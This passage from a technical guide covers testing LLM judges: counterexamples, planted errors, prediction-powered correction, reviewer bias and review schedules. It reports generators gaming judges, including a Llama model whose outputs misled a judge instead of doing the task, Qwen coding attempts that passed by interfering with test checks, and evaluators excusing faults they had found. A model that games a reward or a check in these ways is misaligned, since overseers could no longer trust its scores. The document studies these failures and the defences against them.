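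The new judge also improved mostly at accepting good changes, which would have helped a team worried about false accepts very little. On 43 current changes, including some that the team had used to choose the judge's instructions, it accepted 18 of the 20 good ones, up from 12, but caught only 12 of the 23 bad ones, up from 11.

### Logs of past verdicts: Anthropic's evaluator

Counterexamples can come from logs of past verdicts, correct work with a planted error, plausible failures by strong generators, and high-scoring work found during training. Logs take the least effort to use, because the work and the judge's reasoning already exist.

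In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described correcting a judge this way. When Claude graded its own web designs, it praised them confidently even when they were mediocre, so the engineer gave the grading to a separate agent, the evaluator. The evaluator was lenient too, but making it sceptical was far easier than making the agent that produced the designs critical of its own work.

The engineer turned "Is this design good?" into four criteria:

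- **Design quality:** whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices or only templates, standard components and familiar AI patterns such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** whether spacing, contrast and type sizes are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** whether users can find the main actions and complete their tasks without guessing.

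The first two criteria counted for more because Claude already did well on the others. The evaluator also saw example designs with the engineer's scores for each criterion, which brought its own scores closer to the engineer's taste and made them more consistent. It explored each page in a live browser before scoring it and writing a critique. The generator then improved the design or started again, and this cycle repeated for 5 to 15 rounds.

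Later designs were generally better, but the engineer sometimes preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. The generator could also read the criteria, and a phrase in them about "museum quality" had the side effect of pushing its designs towards a similar look.

The engineer then used Claude Opus 4.5 to build whole applications. A planner wrote the specification, the generator built one feature at a time, and the evaluator clicked through the running program. Before each feature, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For the level editor of a game-making program, that agreement had 27 criteria. The evaluator also scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and any score below the minimum sent the feature back.

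At first the evaluator would find real faults, dismiss them as minor and approve the work. It also tried only obvious actions, so it missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions to address them. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

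The two early problems with the evaluator need different corrections. An evaluator that tests too little needs more actions to try. One that finds faults but excuses them already has the evidence, so it may be better to have it list the faults and let a fixed rule decide which ones fail the work. Minimum scores only partly do this, because an evaluator can still score faulty work too high.

In a comparison on the game-making program, a single agent working alone produced games whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version worked, although a wall too high to jump left the player stuck, and it cost more than 20 times as much. The improvement can't all be credited to the evaluator, because the planner had also expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features. The only trusted label was one person's taste, and the account gives that person's impressions instead of error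 rates.

When Claude Opus 4.6 arrived, the engineer stopped dividing the work into features and had the evaluator grade the program only at the end. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that the new model handled reliably, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing.

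The share of features that work explains part of this. If 98 of 100 features work and the judge accepts 95% of working ones, it wrongly rejects about five and can catch at most two real failures. If only 60 work, it wrongly rejects three and can catch up to 40.

### Planting one error in correct work

Logs contain only the faults that a generator has already produced and somebody has noticed. To test the judge on other faults, someone can change one thing in a piece of correct work. In the message "The pool is closed from 5 pm Friday to 9 am Monday", changing 9 to 8 creates a copy with a known error. Changing "9 am" to "09:00" creates a copy that is still correct, which the judge should accept.

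The *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND, automates both kinds of change. It uses a model to rewrite an answer so that the correct verdict is reversed, or to change only the answer's layout, wording or length. It can also edit an agent's work log so that the log shows the agent breaking a rule. People can then accept, correct or reject each test case before it goes to a judge.

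That review matters because the researchers had to correct 14 of the 16 agent logs in which a model had tried to insert a violation. Three judges then caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. With so few logs, chance could easily explain the difference.

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording, but their averages for four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only partly support this. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict or grade.

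| Benchmark | Unchanged copies | New layout (three kinds) | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PERSUADE (school essays, graded 1 to 6) | 38% | 35–53% | 60% |
| HarmBench (harmful content, yes or no) | 68% | 50–62% | 72% |
| FORTRESS (national security risks, yes or no) | 83% | 73–83% | 58% |

New layouts lowered the scores on HarmBench, but on FORTRESS new wording lowered them more. On PERSUADE the judges did about as badly on unchanged copies as on reformatted ones, so the layout probably wasn't the problem. Each test used only about ten items. Such tests should include unchanged copies, or testers may mistake the judge's ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the edit.

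A judge can reject a faulty copy without finding the fault. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects five datasets from medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts had checked the correct solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, described or located the error. The researchers asked eight models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, whether each solution was correct and what was wrong with the flawed ones. The table gives the best result on each task.

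| Material | Source of the flaws | Correct or flawed? (F1) | Named the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | Experts wrote them | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematics | Models planted them | 0.87 | 87% |
| Medicine | Models made them while answering | 0.94 | 80% |
| Arguments about code | Models made them while arguing | 0.97 | 77% |

The first score is less impressive than it looks because half of the science solutions were correct, so a judge that accepted all of them would get an F1 of 0.67. The score can also miss differences between judges. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaw.

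The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the real problem in 40% of them, and human annotators did so in 26%. A correct conclusion seems to make people and models less likely to notice bad reasoning.

Some of the misses may be disagreements about labels. When o3 saw the correct and flawed versions of a science solution side by side, its description of the first error matched the experts' only 79% of the time. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, which is another possible source of error.

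### Plausible failures from strong generators

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes generators make on their own. A strong generator's errors are usually harder to spot than an edited number, which often contradicts the sentence after it.

A better source of counterexamples is a strong generator's own work on tasks that have a clear check or an expert's answer. The most useful failures are the ones the judge accepted with a high score. Where no trusted label exists, an expert can compare two strong answers that the judge scored equally. If the expert can say why one is better, the explanation can reveal a criterion the judge is missing.

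*Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested a similar idea in training, refining rubrics by comparing pairs of answers. Pairs of excellent answers produced better rubrics than pairs of good ones, and using many varied pairs helped further. The generator soon peaked and then got worse when trained with the original rubrics or rubrics refined on a single pair, but it kept its gains for much longer with repeatedly refined rubrics. Weak answers mostly show a judge how to reject bad work, which a generator soon stops producing in training.

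Kong and colleagues drew their set of about 900 labelled sentences from several sources. Experts wrote examples of rare failures, models wrote borderline cases for people to label, and the rest came from the generator's ordinary output. About 54% of the sentences were faulty, far more than in real use. Such a set is useful for studying the judge's errors, but not for estimating how often faulty work reaches viewers.

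### Why training exposes new errors

Because training rewards a generator for finding the judge's mistakes, even a very rare mistake can become common.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a feature that makes the judge wrongly give full marks. A test of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no such answer (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Training with eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks would produce about 800 such answers, and each would earn a high reward. If every round of training doubled the odds of the feature appearing, about half of all answers would have it after ten rounds, but the judge's accuracy on the original test would be unchanged.

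Liu, Yu and colleagues saw this happen in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate them, only some of which reasoned before scoring. They then used each judge's scores as the reward for training a generator.

Generators trained with non-reasoning judges soon earned almost perfect rewards, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Generators trained with reasoning judges kept improving by both measures.

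The judges' earlier agreement with gpt-oss-120b hadn't predicted this difference. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters had scored 0.88, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion had scored 0.86. Adding a rubric raised the larger judge's agreement to 0.90 but didn't prevent the hacking.

Then the researchers read the outputs. The most successful generator, a small Llama model, had stopped doing the tasks and was producing text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. All 100 outputs they inspected followed the same pattern. This pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's output to a Gemini model's about 90% of the time.

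The researchers had already put rules against manipulation into the judge's instructions, and several further rewrites aimed at this trick also failed. Newer judges may resist it, but the lesson about testing applies to any model. The second judge had the same weakness as the first, so the rising scores looked like success until somebody read the work. People should therefore read high-scoring outputs first, especially after a sudden rise in scores.

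### Qwen's training monitor

Pass-or-fail checks have the same problem. In Qwen Team's coding tasks, the tests examine only the finished code, so a generator can pass by finding an existing solution or interfering with the checks. The team had already blocked many of these shortcuts, but one kind still appeared in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so training would have encouraged the shortcut.

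The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including its commands, the files it opened and its network use. If the record matches a listed pattern of suspicious behaviour, the generator's reward falls. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent studies a sample of attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. New patterns that keep recurring go onto the list for the next stage.

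The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row, which follows from the other two, is the ordinary pass rate.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the tests using a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests cleanly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests either way | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Someone looking only at the ordinary pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the generator worse.

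But "clean" means only that the monitor found nothing suspicious. A success that relies on a shortcut missing from the monitor's list counts as clean, while an innocent action that resembles a shortcut counts against the generator. Training against the monitor also rewards any shortcut the monitor can't recognise. The fall to 0.56% therefore shows that the generator learned to avoid the listed patterns, but it may still use other shortcuts. If people checked the clean successes by other means and found shortcuts in a tenth of them, the true clean rate would be about 54%.

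Rubrics also need updating during training. Once every attempt meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and no longer helps to tell the attempts apart. *RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria with new ones based on the remaining differences between current answers. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model alongside the generator. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric fixed but scores answers on a random selection of its criteria each time, so that the generator can't rely on any one of them. When the criteria change, a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing from one month to the next, so comparisons over time still need a fixed set of old cases.

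### Overfitting to known counterexamples

A judge corrected with counterexamples can learn those cases without learning what they have in common. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 cases by hand and repeatedly adjusted a judge's instructions while running them on DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's agreement with the labels, corrected for chance, was 0.56 on those cases but only 0.35 on 108 new ones. A Kimi model scored 0.71 on both sets, so the new cases weren't simply harder. Kimi was chosen as the main judge.

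Corrections that are too specific have the same effect. After several mistakes about reopening times, someone might tell the pool judge to "check that the reopening time matches the notice". It will then catch every wrong reopening time, and may pay less attention to the closing day. Three kinds of new case can reveal this:

- the same kind of fault in different work, such as a wrong date in a message from a library
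- correct work that resembles the fault, such as "09:00" instead of "9 am"
- a different kind of fault, such as a message that names the wrong pool

All versions of one piece of work belong in the same set. If a correct message is used for tuning and its faulty copy is kept for testing, the judge may pass by recognising the message. Shahidi and colleagues avoided this in their main test by splitting their data by task.

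Cases kept aside also become less useful as a test over time. Each time someone changes the instructions after looking at the results, those cases become part of the tuning, even if nobody copies them into the instructions. The team can then add them to the old cases it reruns after every correction and replace them with newly labelled work from the current generator.

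## How much human review is needed, and how often

When a task has no clear-cut check, people have to label new work, and their time is usually the scarcest resource. Their reviews serve two purposes, which need different samples. Reviewers need a random sample of the judge's verdicts to estimate how often it is wrong. To find new kinds of error, they should look where errors are likely, such as suspiciously high scores, unfamiliar tasks and items on which two judges disagree.

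### Random and targeted samples

If 5% of the items a judge accepts are faulty, a random sample of 60 accepted items has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one faulty item. Reviewers who find none can be fairly confident that the true share is below 5%, but not that it is zero. Ruling out a share of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 items. Reviewers also need to check some rejected items, because a sample of accepted work can't show how much good work the judge rejects.

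A targeted sample finds more errors but exaggerates how common they are. Say a judge accepts 10,000 items, 500 of them from an unfamiliar kind of task. Reviewers check 100 of those 500 and find 20 faulty, then check 100 of the other 9,500 and find 2. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 11%. Weighting each group by its size gives

(500 × 0.20 + 9,500 × 0.02) ÷ 10,000 = 2.9%.

The weighting works only if reviewers choose items at random within each group. If a reviewer picks items because they look odd, nobody can correct for that selection.

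The cases people find hard to rate are a poor guide to where a model judge will fail. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight people with 17 small open models as raters of 1,600 news summaries. It counted a case as hard if the ratings were far from what the summary's quality and the raters' strictness would predict. The models' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, but for hardness the correlation was only about 0.15. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its article was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Rating coherence was hard for the models in 35% of cases and for people in 57%.

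Simple features of the text, such as length, partly predicted which cases would be easy for people but hard for the judges. A team with similar judges should spend its reviewers' time on factual consistency and leave more of the coherence ratings to the judge. The largest judge had 14 billion parameters, so a team using a frontier model should test where its own judge does poorly.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

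A random sample can also correct the judge's overall pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 items. People then check a random 200 of them without seeing its verdicts:

| | People pass it | People fail it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes it | 134 | 30 |
| Judge fails it | 4 | 32 |

The method called prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's measured bias from its pass rate:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all items − (judge's pass rate − people's pass rate, both on the checked items)

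In the example this is 82% − (30 − 4) ÷ 200 = 69%.

The judge's 10,000 verdicts help check whether the 200 human-labelled items were typical. Here, the human labels alone also give 69% (138 ÷ 200). But if reviewers had happened to draw an easier sample, of which the judge passed 86% and people passed 73%, the human labels alone would give 73%, while the correction would still give 82 − 13 = 69%.

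According to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, compared with 6.4 for the human labels alone. Matching the corrected rate's precision without a judge would take about 275 human labels, and that number would rise only to about 280 if the judge had graded an unlimited number of items. The judge's uncorrected rate has a margin of only 0.8 points, but the rate itself, about 82%, is wrong.

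A weighted average of the corrected rate and the plain human rate does slightly better. The corrected rate gets more weight the better the judge predicts people's verdicts. Its best weight here is about 0.69, which makes the estimate from the 200 labels about as precise as a plain human rate from 300.

How much the judge helps depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's, ρ². With b for the share of items that people pass and p for the share that the judge passes,

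ρ² = (share that both pass − b × p)² ÷ (b × (1 − b) × p × (1 − p)).

The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.34, which is borderline by the thresholds in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo's software does not report a correction based on fewer than 15 human labels.

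Arawjo's simulations show that it is dangerous to skip the correction because the judge agrees well with people on a small sample, as many researchers do. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect, probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

Correction helps little, though, when the judge predicts people's preferences poorly. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested the weighted method on pairs of answers where the model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and found a marginal gain. It proposes estimating which comparisons the model is likely to get right and relying mainly on those.

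### Why a judge can at most double the value of human labels

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much any such correction can help. If the judge's raw agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the generator's score (the share of its work that is correct), ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The best correction multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), so 100 labels can then count as at most 200, however many items the judge grades.

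The proof assumes that every item either passes or fails, that the human labels are right, and that reviewers choose items at random. It covers every method that is correct on average and that uses only the verdicts on each item.

A small example shows why the limit exists. Suppose a generator gets 90 of 100 items right, and the judge gives the right verdict on 90 of 100. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the generator. What its verdicts are good for depends on where those 10 mistakes fall:

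| The judge's 10 mistakes | Faulty items caught | Good items rejected | Value of 100 human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on good work | 10 of 10 | 10 | 180 |
| Half on good work, half on faulty work | 5 of 10 | 5 | 125 |
| All on faulty work | 0 of 10 | 0 | 100 |

Even in the best case, half of the judge's rejections are wrong, and only human reviewers can tell which ones. As agreement and the score both approach 100%, the best case approaches 200 but never exceeds it.

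In practice the gain is usually smaller. On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that it exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed the limit when the generator was better than the judge. The gain was also rarely above two when calculated separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used, and it also applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the generator they grade.

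The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a fraction e as many mistakes as the generator, and both are right at least half the time, the maximum number of times each label can count rises from 2 to 2 ÷ e. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the generator could in principle make each label count eight times. A source document, a reference answer or a tool can give a judge this kind of advantage.

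The real gain can be far below this ceiling. The judge in the 10,000-item example is more accurate than the generator (83% against 69%), so the theorem's limit of two doesn't apply. The ceiling there is about 3.6, but the judge makes the labels only 1.5 times as valuable. When GPT-4o judged its own factorisations, it accepted more wrong answers than correct ones, and by the same formula 100 labels would be worth only about 131.

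The theorem applies only to estimating an average, so a judge that saves few labels may still be good at choosing between attempts or deciding which items a person should read first.

### Planning the number of labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same mathematics to plan a review in advance. The planner first works out T, the number of human labels the study would need without a judge. If the judge grades N items, the number of human labels still needed is

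n = N × (1 − ρ²) ÷ (N ÷ T − ρ²).

With T = 200 and a good judge (ρ² = 0.7), people need to label about 92 items if the judge grades 400, and 65 if it grades 2,000. However many items the judge grades, the number never falls below T × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 for this judge and 132 for the borderline judge in the earlier example. Having the judge grade more items therefore soon saves little more human time.

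The planner has to estimate ρ² from a small pilot. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the study will have too few labels, so it is safer to plan with a value somewhat below the pilot's estimate.

Reviewers should also check more items where the judge is worse at predicting people's labels. One of Kim's examples has 1,000 items, half with a ρ² of 0.8 and half with 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 labels without a judge takes at least 94 human labels, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Splitting the labels evenly would take about 101, so the best split saves only about seven labels. But putting 150 labels in the half that the judge predicts well raises the total to 195.

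### Accepting a small bias for a steadier estimate

The theorem covers only methods that are correct on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives up that property to reduce random error. Its method jointly estimates the generator's failure rate, the share of faulty work that the judge rejects, and the share of good work that the judge rejects. The method uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates and rules out any solution outside those ranges.

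In the 10,000-item example, people found 62 faulty items among the 200 they reviewed, and the judge had rejected 32 of those 62. The method would estimate the judge's error detection rate at between about 44% and 59%. This is a 75% interval, so the true rate will lie outside it about one time in four.

On tests that included toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference, roughly the benefit of 10% more labels. A version that splits the items by the judge's confidence cut the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

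If the range is wrong, it causes a bias that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, the range for how often the judge rejects good work matters most, because nearly all the items are good. Prediction-powered inference is the safer default for a figure that a team will publish or track for years. The bounded method suits a quick estimate from a few dozen labels, preferably in the version that allows for differences between items.

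### When to review again

A correction applies only to the judge, generator and kind of work covered by the human-reviewed sample. Suppose a better generator replaces the one in the 10,000-item example and gets 90% of items right, while the judge still accepts 97% of correct work and rejects 52% of faulty work. The judge will then pass about 92% of items. Subtracting the old 13-point correction would give 79%, which is 11 points below the true 90%.

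A team also needs new labels when it changes the judge, even if the new model is supposed to be better. In a July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of two model families on 18 combinations of upgrade and dataset. Only two combinations showed a reliable gain, both from replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the 4-billion one. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons showed a reliable gain. Three different judges came first across four datasets, so a judge that is better on someone else's benchmark may not be better on a team's own work.

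Two judges with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time, they can disagree on as many as 40% of items. When a team upgrades its judge and sees the same accuracy on the old cases, the new judge may still make false accepts that the old one didn't.

Smaller changes can matter too. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a colleague who makes a judge more lenient by fixing a typo in its prompt. This is easy to miss if a different team runs the judge.

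The software that reads the judge's output can also change the results. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate before deciding, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But whenever the software couldn't read a first verdict, it counted it as a vote for answer A and kept no record of doing so, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. A team should therefore store the judge's version, its full instructions, the material it saw, its raw output and whether the software could read the verdict.

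| Change | Review needed |
| --- | --- |
| New judge, or a new version of the same one | Rerun the old labelled cases, then label a new random sample |
| New generator | Label a new random sample of its work |
| New instructions, material or software for the judge | Rerun the old cases, then label a small random sample, or a full one if many verdicts change |
| New kind of task | Have people decide every item until there are enough labels to test the judge |
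| Unexplained jump in the judge's pass rate | Read the highest-scoring items, then label a new random sample |

### When the reviewers are wrong

All these corrections move the judge's figure towards the reviewers' figure, which may also be wrong. If reviewers pass a fifth of the faulty items and fail 2% of the good ones, they will report a pass rate of 69% when 63% of the work is correct. Labelling more items in the same way would make their figure more precise but would not remove this error.

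People often disagree, as the experts in the EuroExec study did about business memos, and how much they disagree depends on the material. On one set of answers in Yang and colleagues' audit, people's chance-corrected agreement was 0.92 and the best model judge reached 0.75, so the judge had room to improve. On a set of technical support answers, people reached 0.56 and the best judge 0.62. More labels from single reviewers would hardly help there. The team would do better to have two people label each item and discuss their differences, because the standard itself may be unclear.

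Reviewers also tire. When only one item in 20 is faulty, a reviewer who has just passed 40 good ones may read the next less carefully. A team can measure this by mixing in items with known faults and comparing the share the reviewer catches early and late in a session. If the share falls, the sessions are too long.

Reviewers' deference to the judge is harder to notice because it makes the results look better. In the 10,000-item example, people and the judge disagreed on 34 of 200 items. If the reviewers had seen the judge's verdicts first and accepted half of the 34 they would otherwise have rejected, agreement would have risen from 83% to 91.5%, making the judge seem more accurate. The corrected pass rate would have risen from 69% to 75.5%, a less accurate estimate. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they see the judge's.

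Even an expert's careful answer key can be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. They converted the answers to numbers so that no model judge was needed. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems than it had. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every such case the model's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. After the last runs, the researchers also found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, and they changed the key to allow for the different choices.

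*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent model errors from six benchmarks. They traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer and 95 to the grader, and only 19 were real mistakes by the model. One rule-based grader gave no credit for P ÷ (3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6 × P ÷ 18. Corrections and the removal of bad questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, from 47% to 79%.

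As generators improve, wrong answer keys cause a growing share of the apparent failures, just as faulty software tests do. If a generator is wrong on 2 of 100 tasks and the key is wrong on 6 others, the key causes 6 of the 8 apparent failures.

Rechecking only the failures introduces bias, because it can raise the generator's score but never lower it. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They would have missed a wrong answer that happened to match a wrong key. Such a match is unlikely with the long numbers in *TheoPhysEval*, but quite possible with yes/no verdicts. Reviewers should recheck a random sample of passes as well as the failures.

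### Letting a model help the reviewer

The physics results show that a strong model can help experts find their own mistakes. A model's objection gives a reviewer something specific to check, such as a sign error in one line. But a convincing wrong objection can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct verdict. Ansari and colleagues' auditors saw the model's responses while assessing the questions, so they may occasionally have given the model too much credit. For one benchmark, CritPt, they worked out the answers independently, which is a better safeguard but takes much longer.

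A compromise is to review in two steps. The reviewer first decides without help and records a verdict and a reason. The reviewer then sees the judge's verdict and reasons and may change the recorded verdict, but has to name the evidence that justified the change. If the reviewer and the judge still disagree, or if the reviewer has adopted the judge's verdict, a second person decides without seeing either verdict.

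Keeping the first reviewer's verdicts from before and after they see the model's reasons makes it possible to measure whether the reasons help. Suppose reviewers change 20 verdicts after seeing the reasons, and the second reviewer agrees with 15 of the changes. The reasons then led to 15 corrections and 5 new mistakes. If the second reviewer agrees with only 10, the reasons produced no net improvement. Some of the unchanged verdicts need the same independent check, since the first reviewer and the model may have made the same mistake.

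### A sample schedule

The following schedule is for a judge that grades 10,000 items a month and accepts about 80% of them. Each item takes a person ten minutes to check, and the team wants no more than 5% of the accepted work to be faulty.

| When | What people review | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the judge goes into use | 200 random items | Calculate the corrected pass rate and the share of accepted work that is faulty. Don't start if that share is clearly above 5% |
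| Every week | 75 random items, about 60 of which the judge accepted | Read every false accept. If there are seven or more, stop releasing work on the judge's approval alone |
| Every week | 25 targeted items, such as very high scores and unusual tasks | Use the errors to correct the judge, but leave these items out of the pass rate |
| Every month | 30 items that someone has already reviewed, plus 10 with known faults | Measure how often reviewers disagree and what they miss |
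| After a change of judge, generator or kind of task | 200 new random items | Discard the old correction and calculate a new one |

The judge in the earlier example would fail at the first step, because 30 of the 164 items it passed were faulty.

The limit of seven keeps false alarms rare. If exactly 5% of the accepted work is faulty, seven or more faults will turn up in about 3% of weeks. If the share rises to 10%, the chance of an alarm is 39% in any one week and 86% within four weeks. A team that needs to catch such a rise sooner has to review more items each week.

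The weekly reviews take nearly 17 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours a month to check everything. If several months pass without an alarm or a change, the team could halve the random sample. Reviewing 30 accepted items a week instead of 60 lowers the chance of seeing at least one false accept from 95% to 79% when 5% of accepted items are faulty.

These numbers don't suit work that takes hours to check. The EuroExec experts needed five hours per task, and at that rate 75 items would take 375 hours a week. A team could instead spread the 75 items over several months and let people make the important decisions themselves. Reviewers could also check only the claims a decision depends on, though they would then miss faults elsewhere.
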